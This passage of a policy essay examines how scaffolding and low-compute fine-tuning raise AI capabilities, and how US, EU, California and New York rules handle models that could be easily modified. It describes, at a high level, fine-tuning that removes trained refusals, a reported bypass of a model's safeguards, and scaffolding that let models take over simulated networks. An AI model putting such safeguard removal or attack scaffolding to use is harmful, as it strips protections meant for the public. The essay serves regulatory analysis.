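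OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains why these features matter. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the model's oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Turning on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

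The table shows some of Astra's results on ARC Prize's semi-private games, which are harder than the public ones. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, for $40,705 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, for $38,166 | 98.0%, for $21,298 |
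| None | 35.2%, for $49,791 | 96.7%, for $23,457 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. The gap is 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting.

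A regulator who tested Astra only with the Standard harness would have underestimated what a customer could get from it, even if the adapter adds nothing to the model and the Standard harness just handicaps it. One can fairly argue for that view when deciding which score best describes Astra, since OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning.

The two scores give an unusually clean comparison, because the model and the games stayed the same while the software around the model changed. Neither score measures danger, since the games involve no chemistry, biology or hacking, and ARC Prize notes that the games' fixed rules and goals don't represent the complexity of the real world.

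The gain from scaffolding can vary widely between tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers built after studying a few of the public games. The harness raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game. On another game, the model scored 0.0 per cent with or without it.

### An estimate from 2023

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure gains like these in a common unit. They reviewed techniques that developers apply after a model's main training, including tools, prompts, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data. For each technique, they asked how much more computing power the developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement.

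They call this the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of computing C, and a technique then raises its score on some test. If a model without the technique would need an amount of computing C′ to reach the higher score, then:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Davidson and colleagues give the example of an agent program that has a model write several solutions to a programming problem, test them and reflect on what went wrong. GPT-3.5 with this program did better on a set of programming problems than GPT-4 did with only a few solved examples in its prompt. They estimated that GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much computing to train, so by that estimate the program helped GPT-3.5 more than a tenfold increase in training computing would have. The program needed no fine-tuning, but it was expensive to run. It could try five solutions at each of eight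 steps and called the model twice for each, so a problem could take 80 calls instead of one.

The table gives this example with four others. The gains apply only to the tests on which Davidson and colleagues based them.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | More than 13 | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
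| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9 | None | 10 times |
| Agent program | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained checker | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" found that most of the techniques it reviewed improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. The paper puts the computing for GPT-4's training at about $50 million, so 1 per cent would be $500,000 and 0.01 per cent would be $5,000. The techniques can also raise the cost of each use, which matters a great deal to a company with millions of customers but not much to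 someone who needs a single good answer.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are rough. They ran no experiments of their own, and some of the models they compared differed in more than the amount of computing used to train them. A high estimate may also mean only that extra training does little to raise scores on a particular test.

Compute-equivalent gain is least useful for scaffolding. A model with no tools cannot browse the web or run code however long its developer trains it, so the ratio has no meaning for those tasks. The paper's table has no figure for two of its three kinds of scaffolding. Astra's jump from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent also has no known compute-equivalent gain, because nobody has published how much more training would produce the same jump on the Standard harness.

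### Scaffolding in safety tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, spent two weeks improving the scaffolding around one leading model by changing its instructions, its tools and the design of the agent. The model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025.

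The institute's best scaffolding also reached a 25 per cent success rate with about 13 per cent of the tokens its unimproved scaffolding needed. At that success rate, an attacker's budget would go nearly eight times as far.

Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University found a much larger effect in 2025. They tested six models, none fine-tuned for cybersecurity, on ten simulated computer networks. The models failed almost completely on their own, but with a toolkit that turned their plans into working commands, they took over five of the networks fully and four partly. This is probably close to the most that scaffolding can add, because the researchers had built some of the tools for these particular networks. The networks also had no active defences, and the attacks relied on known flaws.

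Published scores often leave out much of what scaffolding adds. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute acknowledged that its simple scaffolding and its limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt understate what models can do. It keeps both so that it can compare models. In a separate experiment, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. Davidson and colleagues had recommended that testers use the best enhancements available and still treat the result as a lower bound.

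### Newer models need less help

Some of these gains shrink as models improve. On a public test of software engineering, the UK AI Security Institute compared the best scaffolding built by outsiders with a minimal version. The difference was largest in late 2024, when the better scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent, and it has since narrowed. The institute is not sure why. Models may now do more of the work themselves, the test may have become so easy that it no longer shows the difference, or scaffolding developers may not have caught up with the latest models.

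Anthropic reported a similar change in January 2026. Without the special toolkit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke into one of the simulated networks in two of five attempts, whereas an older model had failed. But Sonnet 4.5 still could not make meaningful progress without the toolkit on five of the nine networks in that round of tests.

Much of Astra's score also comes from the model itself. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent on the Standard harness, so changing the model added about 55 points and changing the harness added a further 37.

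The gains are shrinking partly because developers build successful scaffolding into their next models. *ARC-AGI-3* traces how step-by-step reasoning began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and later became part of o1, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering. In the 2023 estimates, prompting a model to reason this way improved it as much as training it with more than nine times the compute. The prompt adds much less to a model that already reasons this way.

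Models can also write some of their own scaffolding. ARC Prize saw Astra build a set of tools for each game in a third harness, which let the model run code. For a maze with moving guards, it wrote one program to find a path and another to predict the patrols, then checked the predictions against what happened. An attacker with such a model may need less programming skill than the people who built the earlier toolkits.

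A model that no longer needs the scaffolding toolkit is closer to danger as released, so the smaller gains from scaffolding in newer models don't make them safer. Newer models are easier to classify, though, because a simple test is more likely to reveal what they can do. Older models remain in use, and better scaffolding can still improve them.

### What separates scaffolding from fine-tuning

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) treats fine-tuning and scaffolding as two ways of modifying someone else's model. But they differ in what they change, who can do them and when, and these differences matter for classification.

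Adding scaffolding doesn't change a model's weights, so a tester who examined them would find the same model as before, whereas fine-tuning produces new weights that the tester can class as a separate model. A rule based on training compute wouldn't cover scaffolding either, because writing the software uses no training compute.

Unlike fine-tuning, scaffolding works through the ordinary interface of a hosted model, so a closed model can be one step from danger even if its developer doesn't offer fine-tuning. The developer can still monitor what customers send and receive, and can restrict features or cut off a customer who seems to be building something dangerous. Scaffolding also doesn't remove the model's trained refusals. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can remove them by fine-tuning and then add scaffolding without being monitored.

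Timing is the hardest difference to write into a rule, because anyone can write new scaffolding after a regulator has classed the model. OpenAI's two settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games without any retraining. Outsiders can do similar work. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with its open-source harness, against 30.16 per cent on the official leaderboard. The higher score is the vendor's own figure, presumably from the easier public games, so the real difference may be smaller.

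Suppose a regulator treats a score of 50 on a hacking test as dangerous. A model scores 43 with the best scaffolding available, so the regulator puts it in a lower class. A year later, someone spends two weeks improving the scaffolding and gains nine points, about what the UK institute achieved. The model now scores 52, although its weights have not changed.

The Convention's guidelines cover a final stage wherever it takes place, but they rest on the assumption that a precursor's distance from a weapon is fairly stable. If a chemist discovered a new way to make an agent from an unlisted chemical, that chemical would be closer to a weapon, but anyone using the discovery would still need the chemical, the equipment and the skill. Publishing better scaffolding can bring every copy of a model closer to danger at once, and perhaps several other models too.

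Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, which means applying protective measures at a lower level of ability than the one considered dangerous. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10 per cent of the time and a threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. In the example above, a buffer of ten points would have put the model in the stricter class from the start.

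A buffer of that size would not have covered the gain from the toolkit that took models from almost complete failure to full control of five networks. A buffer large enough to cover it would put many models that nobody would ever make dangerous in the strict class. Regulators could use a smaller buffer if they retested old models whenever scaffolding improved. The developer of a hosted model could then add safeguards or withdraw the model, but the developer of an open-weight model could not.

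## The US definition of models that "could be easily modified"

A safety buffer accounts for later improvements to a model by lowering the capability threshold. A government can also include those improvements in its definition of a dangerous model. The United States did this in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered models that "could be easily modified" to do well at dangerous tasks. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, and no general federal rule appears to have used that test since.

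### What the definition covered

The White House order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) used the term "dual-use foundation models" for models that met every condition in the table.

| Condition | Effect |
|---|---|
| Trained on "broad data" and applicable "across a wide range of contexts" | Leaves out specialist models |
| "Generally uses self-supervision", which means learning from raw data without human labels | Fits nearly all large language models |
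| Has "at least tens of billions of parameters" (weights) | Leaves out small models, with no exact minimum |
| "Exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit," high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety | Brings in some models that are not dangerous as released |

The conditions on breadth exclude MegaSyn, the drug-discovery software, even though it resembles a chemical precursor. The condition on size excludes the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, which had 6.9 billion weights each. A minimum size spares hobbyists and small companies, but it becomes a worse guide to danger as small models improve.

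The order gave examples of dangerous tasks: helping non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. It did not set a score that would count as "high levels of performance" on any of these tasks.

### Added abilities and safeguards

The words "could be easily modified to exhibit" covered abilities that could be added to a model. A model that could not yet help anyone build a weapon met this condition if a little fine-tuning would teach it to do so.

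A separate sentence applied the definition to models "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" against misuse of the dangerous ability. Without it, a developer could have argued that a model that always refuses dangerous requests does not exhibit the dangerous ability.

The sentence on safeguards does not contain the word "easily". If a model had a dangerous ability, it could meet the definition however hard its safeguards were to remove, even if it was a closed model behind strong filters. A model without the ability could qualify only if it could be easily modified to gain it.

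This gave developers a reason to filter their training data. A model trained to refuse would still meet the definition, but a filtered model would meet it only if someone could easily teach it the missing material.

The order's wording is more ambiguous about abilities that a model gains from scaffolding, such as a web browser. The order defined an "AI model" as a component of an information system and an "AI system" as any software or tool that operates using AI. Giving a model a browser changes the system but arguably not the model. But a model that succeeds at a dangerous task with a browser could be said to exhibit the ability, whether or not anyone has modified it.

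### How easy is "easily"?

The order did not define "easily" in terms of cost, skill or time, and a modification can be easy by one of these measures and hard by another. Retraining the filtered models took little computing power, but it needed an expensive dataset and perhaps expert help. A government laboratory might find that easy when a small group would not, and the order did not specify which kind of user it meant.

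A regulator can sometimes apply the definition without measuring exactly how easily a model could be modified. The gpt-oss model stayed below OpenAI's High capability threshold even after OpenAI retrained it as a well-funded adversary might. If that threshold is roughly what the order meant by high performance, gpt-oss would have been outside this part of the definition on any reasonable reading of "easily".

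The vague wording could cover methods of modification that nobody had thought of in 2023, but developers had to guess how officials would read it. Two companies with similar models could have reached opposite conclusions in good faith.

### What companies had to report

The definition triggered a duty to report, but no licence was required to train or release a dual-use foundation model. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports.

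The reporting duty applied to companies that were developing "potential" dual-use foundation models or showed an intention to develop them, so it could begin before a model existed. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the weights, how they protected the training and the weights, and their models' safety test results.

The order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance for those tests. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. The reporting section did not itself require a company to fine-tune its model and test the result. A company that had tested only the released version could report only those results, which would provide little evidence about whether the model "could be easily modified" to become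 dangerous.

### The compute threshold

Companies needed to know whether to report before they had a finished model to test. The order therefore required the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, a company had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

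Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The interim threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

The compute figure substituted for a much harder judgement about what a model could do or become. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, without testing anything dangerous. A rough measure is defensible when the only consequence is a report, because the developer of a harmless model loses little by filing one.

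But compute is a poor measure for a model that becomes dangerous after a little fine-tuning. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and someone fine-tunes it with 1 per cent more. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed produced a compute-equivalent gain of more than fivefold. With a fivefold gain, the model would perform on the relevant test like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, though its actual total would be 3.03 × 10^25, less than a third of the interim threshold. If its new ability was dangerous, the original model could meet the definition despite being far below the threshold.

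The threshold was also high for its time. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) gave GPT-4 as an example of the models the order was meant to cover. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

For biology, the interim reporting threshold may have covered models that the definition did not. Developers had to report a model trained mainly on genetic sequences if its training used more than 10^23 operations, although the definition requires "broad" data, which genetic sequences arguably are not.

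### The NTIA report on open weights

The order also required advice on open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, opened a public consultation in February 2024 with *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*. Its report to the president, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, came out that July.

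NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring and advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time". A fact sheet from NTIA (2024) applied this advice to "currently available systems".

The government would collect evidence, evaluate it and act if necessary. NTIA listed restricting access to models among the possible actions, and acknowledged that its report gave relatively little insight into future releases.

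Supporters of open weights had a good case on the evidence available in 2024. In *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024), the Open Technology Institute welcomed the agency's recognition that open models can help public safety, competition, research and the United States' global position. A restriction would have threatened those benefits, while the marginal risk of the models then available looked small or uncertain.

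The argument against waiting is that if evidence of danger comes from a model people have already downloaded, a restriction can only affect later models. To partly address this problem, OpenAI suggested in its comment to the consultation that an open-weight model be tested before release to see how a malicious party could feasibly modify it, including by fine-tuning. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss the following year.

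Monitoring also requires people and information. NTIA found that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks, and much of its recommendation was about building that capacity. A reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 could have supplied some of the information, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than six months after the NTIA report (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The report itself was only advice and imposed no requirements that could be revoked.

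### The export rule on weights

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration had also placed export controls on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect on 13 January 2025, although companies did not have to comply until 15 May. Exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country would require a licence. According to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, officials would normally approve licences for a group of favoured countries and refuse them for the rest.

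The threshold was again 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the Bureau of Industry and Security regarded training compute as "a reasonable proxy for the performance" of a model. Yet one of the dangers the bureau described was a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences that could guide non-experts in making weapons. Such a specialist model would probably fall far below the threshold, and the control on model weights had no lower threshold for biology like the one in Executive Order 14110.

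The rule exempted open weights, even though these are the models that strangers can modify most freely. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) promised that the rule would not "in any way inhibit" their publication. The rule was meant to stop foreign adversaries from getting weights that American companies kept secret, and weights that anyone can download are no longer secret.

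According to ArentFox Schiff, the rule counted compute from later training as well as pre-training. A developer who used 9 × 10^25 operations and then 2 × 10^25 more would exceed the threshold. But fine-tuning that added 1 per cent could push a model over it only if the model had already used about 9.9 × 10^25. The test depended on the total amount of training, even if a small part of that training had added a dangerous ability.

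The rule also covered some help with training future models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* lists a warning sign for companies that rent out computing power, which is that certain foreign customers want to train a model above the threshold. This provision applied before a model existed, but only on the basis of how much compute its training would use.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. A year later, the GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit office, found that the department had not completed the rescission, so the rule was still legally in effect, though not enforced.

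### The federal position in 2026

Apart from state laws, no general US text in force in December 2026 appears to classify a model by what someone could easily turn it into. Even as written, the export rule bases its control on compute and exempts published models. Its text was still in the federal regulations on 7 August 2026, when the eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* referred to the controlled weights.

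President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created the category of "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models belong in it, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

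Executive Order 14409 uses a test of abilities, which is more direct than a compute threshold, and developers can ask for a decision while a model is still in development. But the order does not mention later modification or the removal of safeguards. Its category also depends only on cyber capabilities, so being one step from danger in biology would not qualify a model.

Officials could still test modified versions under the classified process, but outsiders cannot check whether they do. CBS News reported on 10 September 2026 that the administration had finished the voluntary framework in August without publishing it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The Congressional Research Service warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

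Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department went much further and sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way around the safeguards and could use the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June, the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

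If those reports are right, the department judged the models by what they could do without their safeguards, as Executive Order 14110 would have done. But the letter set no general test, and its legal basis is uncertain. Mayer Brown notes that the department had earlier advised that remote access to software was not an export, and one of Anthropic's customers has sued to overturn the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models. If Anthropic is right, a general rule based on bypassed safeguards would have covered those models too.

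## The EU rule for those who modify a model

The United States has no general federal rule on what a model could easily be turned into, but the European Union has a rule for people who modify models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), an outsider who modifies a model takes on a developer's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Fine-tuning that takes little computing falls far below that threshold, so the EU relies on the original developer to anticipate it.

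### Which models the AI Act puts in its higher class

The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and supplies it on the EU market under their own name. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and most must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models, protect them against theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

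A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the revoked US order. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

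A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. But the European Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for leaving the class. Like the US order, the EU rule therefore applies even if a model refuses harmful requests.

The standard for "high-impact capabilities" rises as the leading models improve, because the Commission does not tie it to a fixed level. A developer whose model has fallen well behind could argue that it no longer belongs in the class, even if it has every capability that caused concern in the leading models two years earlier. A capability threshold such as OpenAI's "High" avoids this problem because it depends on what a model can do rather than how it compares with other models.

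### The one-third rule

Under the preamble to the AI Act, modifying or fine-tuning a model can produce a new one, but the Act does not specify when the modifier becomes a provider. The Commission treats modifiers as providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It uses the amount of training compute as an "indicative criterion" for such a change, with two fallback figures for modifiers who cannot be expected to know the original amount and cannot estimate it.

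| What the modifier knows | Line for becoming a provider |
|---|---|
| The original model's training compute, at least roughly | One third of that amount |
| Not the compute, but the original has systemic risk | One third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Not the compute, and the original does not have systemic risk | One third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 |

The figure of 10^23 is the Commission's rough minimum for calling a model general-purpose.

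A modifier who exceeds the threshold has to document only the modification and the data used for it. However, if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks.

The one-third rule applies only to those who modify a model independently of its original provider. The Commission treats everything the provider does to the model after pretraining starts, or has another firm do on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider therefore cannot avoid its duties by paying a contractor to do the fine-tuning.

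The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A Mayer Brown briefing (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after these. The year may be a mistake for 2025, or the briefing may refer to a newer edition.

### A fine-tune 20,000 times below the line

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, which puts it well inside the systemic-risk class. An outsider who modifies the model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than 2 × 10^25 operations. A fine-tune of 10^21 operations uses one 20,000th of that amount. A modern AI chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second could finish the fine-tune in about a month but would need nearly 1,600 years to reach the threshold.

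Even fine-tuning with 1 per cent of the original training compute, the upper end of what Davidson and colleagues found typical, would use only 6 × 10^23 operations. That is about a thirty-third of the amount that makes someone a provider.

If nobody outside the company can estimate how much compute the original training used, a fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 operations applies, a sixth of the ordinary one. Oddly, a firm that used 5 × 10^24 operations would therefore be a provider only if it did not know the original figure. The fine-tune of 10^21 operations would be more than 3,000 times too small under either threshold.

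There also seems to be a gap around 10^25 operations. Someone could take a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, which the Act does not presume to have systemic risk, and add 2.5 × 10^24 more. The total would be 1.05 × 10^25, above the threshold for that presumption, but the modifier would have used less than a third of the original compute. The original developer would not be responsible for an outsider's work, so under the compute thresholds alone, nobody would be the provider of the modified model. The Commission could still decide otherwise, since its criterion is only indicative.

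Scaffolding does not add to the compute count. A company that builds a model into a product with tools and a browser may become the provider of an AI system, which has its own rules, but it does not become the provider of the model. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) saw a similar weakness in the 10^25 presumption. He argued that the Act's focus on "models" was becoming a liability as systems and agents became larger sources of risk, and that a training-compute threshold could miss abilities a model gains by reasoning at length before answering.

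The guidelines, published six months later, partly met this criticism. A developer assessing systemic risk must count the computing used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating private training data. But a developer who uses distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, need not count the training of the "parent" model. A developer could distil a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations into a smaller one using 10^24, a tenth of the threshold at which systemic risk is presumed, and keep some of the parent's ability.

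### Why the Commission set the line so high

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The guidelines say that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and that it is mainly forward-looking.

The number of modifiers is a good reason for restraint in regulating them. Williams and colleagues report that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of the year. Most of these customers presumably do ordinary work, like the hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters, and would gain nothing from a duty to assess systemic risk.

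The Commission set the threshold relative to the computing used in the original training because fine-tuning on the same data takes more computing for a larger model. A fixed threshold would treat two companies differently for doing the same work on models of different sizes.

Removing safeguards takes so little training that a fraction low enough to cover it would also cover the hospital and nearly everyone else who modifies a model. Williams and colleagues add that a developer can stop just short of any such threshold.

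The Commission's principle might cover some modifications that fall below its one-third threshold. Removing the refusals from a model that can help people make weapons could reasonably count as a significant change in systemic risk, however little computing it took. But the FAQ presents the one-third figure as the test itself, so a company that relied on the FAQ could fairly complain if the Commission later applied the principle without that figure.

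No version of the rule would cover someone who fine-tunes a model in private to plan an attack. The rule applies to providers, who supply a model on the EU market, and an attacker has no reason to supply the model to anyone. Police and criminal law have to deal with that person. At most, the rule could discourage companies and hobbyists from publishing an altered model that an attacker could use instead of making one.

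### What the original developer has to test

The Commission justifies the one-third line by saying that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how a modification above it would change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider can often foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should include them in its own assessment.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, describes how a provider can do this. Signing is voluntary. The chapter on safety and security is for providers of models with systemic risk, and four of its commitments bear on modification:

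- Developers test their models with strong elicitation, which means trying to draw out the most a model can do. The methods include fine-tuning and scaffolding, and the effort should match what a realistic attacker could manage.
- They treat the ease of removing a model's safeguards, its access to tools and the way they release it as possible sources of risk.
- Their safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they release the model.
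- When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they leave a safety margin for abilities that may improve after the tests.

OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible is close to what the commitment on elicitation requires. The safety margin resembles the buffer that Davidson and colleagues proposed. The commitment on robust safeguards is the hardest to meet for an open-weight model, because fine-tuning can remove trained refusals. A developer would have to show that the model is safe enough without them, or withhold the weights.

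These commitments address fine-tuning that uses little compute better than the one-third rule does, because they depend on what a modified model can do. They also apply before release, when the developer can still change its plans. But they cover only models in the systemic-risk class. The developer of an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations has no such duty unless the Commission designates the model, even though one more step might make it dangerous.

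Some developers may also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in July 2025. A provider that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act, and the Commission warns that such providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. An open-source licence does not exempt the provider of a systemic-risk model from its duties.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, order the provider to reduce the model's risks or recall it, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would work only for a closed model.

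The Commission sent its first formal requests for information that same month. One set covered model security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, which dates the requests to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

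### How California and New York count later training

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by calling the last part of its training a modification.

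The law's duties fall on a developer that has itself used, or plans to use, that much computing, so an outsider who uses 10^21 operations to modify somebody else's frontier model does not become a frontier developer. A large developer that substantially modifies its own model must publish a new transparency report before releasing the modified version, but the developer sets out what it regards as substantial in its own published framework.

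New York's legislature treated distillation differently in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered a model distilled from one of these if the distillation cost more than $5 million. A distilled model could therefore be covered because of the model it came from, whereas the EU doesn't count the original model's training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that would bring it closer to SB 53, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

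Even the 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have missed most cheap modifications. Its $5 million minimum for distillation is far more than it costs to remove a model's safeguards, and it had no equivalent minimum for fine-tuning by outsiders.

### Duties for modifiers who knew the risk

Williams and colleagues propose starting with the original developer. They recommend voluntary guidance for everyone, then a legal duty on developers of regulated models to identify modifications that could raise the risk to an unacceptable level and to guard against them where feasible. A company that sells fine-tuning, for example, could vet its customers, watch for training data about weapons and cut off anyone who had disabled the safeguards.

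Original developers are relatively few and generally have the money and expertise to do this. But they cannot predict every modification, and many of the measures are impractical for open weights. A developer liable for what its customers do might also ban modification, which would hurt companies that adapt models for hospitals and for languages with few speakers.

Regulating modifiers directly would let a regulator act against the person who created the danger. But modifiers are numerous, often small, and may know little about how the original model works. Some would break the rules by accident, because fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's safety training, according to research that Williams and colleagues cite.

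For these reasons, they would have governments watch for harm from modified models before imposing duties on modifiers. If the evidence justified it, they suggest a test with three questions:

1. Do the regulations already cover the original model?
2. Did the modifier intentionally or knowingly make a significant change to its safeguards?
3. If not, did the modifier have another reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk?

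A modifier would have duties only if the answer was yes to question 1 and to at least one of questions 2 and 3. The modifier would then have to register with the authorities and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that new measures had dealt with it. Reasons to expect an unacceptable risk could include a warning from the original developer, a marked improvement at tasks used in high-risk fields, or the use of a large amount of computing power.

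The table applies this test and the EU's one-third rule to changes that an outsider might make to the model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations.

| Change | Provider under the EU's one-third line? | Duties under the three-question test? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on discharge letters, 10^21 operations | No | No |
| Removing refusals, 10^21 operations | No | Yes |
| Training on hazardous biology, 10^21 operations | No | Yes, if the modifier had reason to expect an unacceptable risk |
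| Scaffolding that greatly improves hacking | No | Yes, on the same condition |
| Training in a new language, 3 × 10^25 operations | Yes | Possibly, because of the amount of computing |

The three-question test covers the changes that take little compute and that the one-third threshold misses, and it excludes most harmless work. Williams and colleagues also suggest a possible exemption if the original developer has shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. This would reward developers for running tests like OpenAI's on gpt-oss, and it would spare researchers who remove refusals from a model that is harmless anyway.

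Proving what somebody knew is harder than counting operations. A modifier can claim not to have known that a change was risky, and the original developer's warnings would then be important evidence. Question 1 also excludes any model that was originally too small to be regulated. Williams and colleagues accept that a less advanced model could in theory become dangerous after large improvements, but they want duties on modifiers to reinforce existing regulation, not extend it to models it doesn't already cover.

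### Lessons from explosives and food

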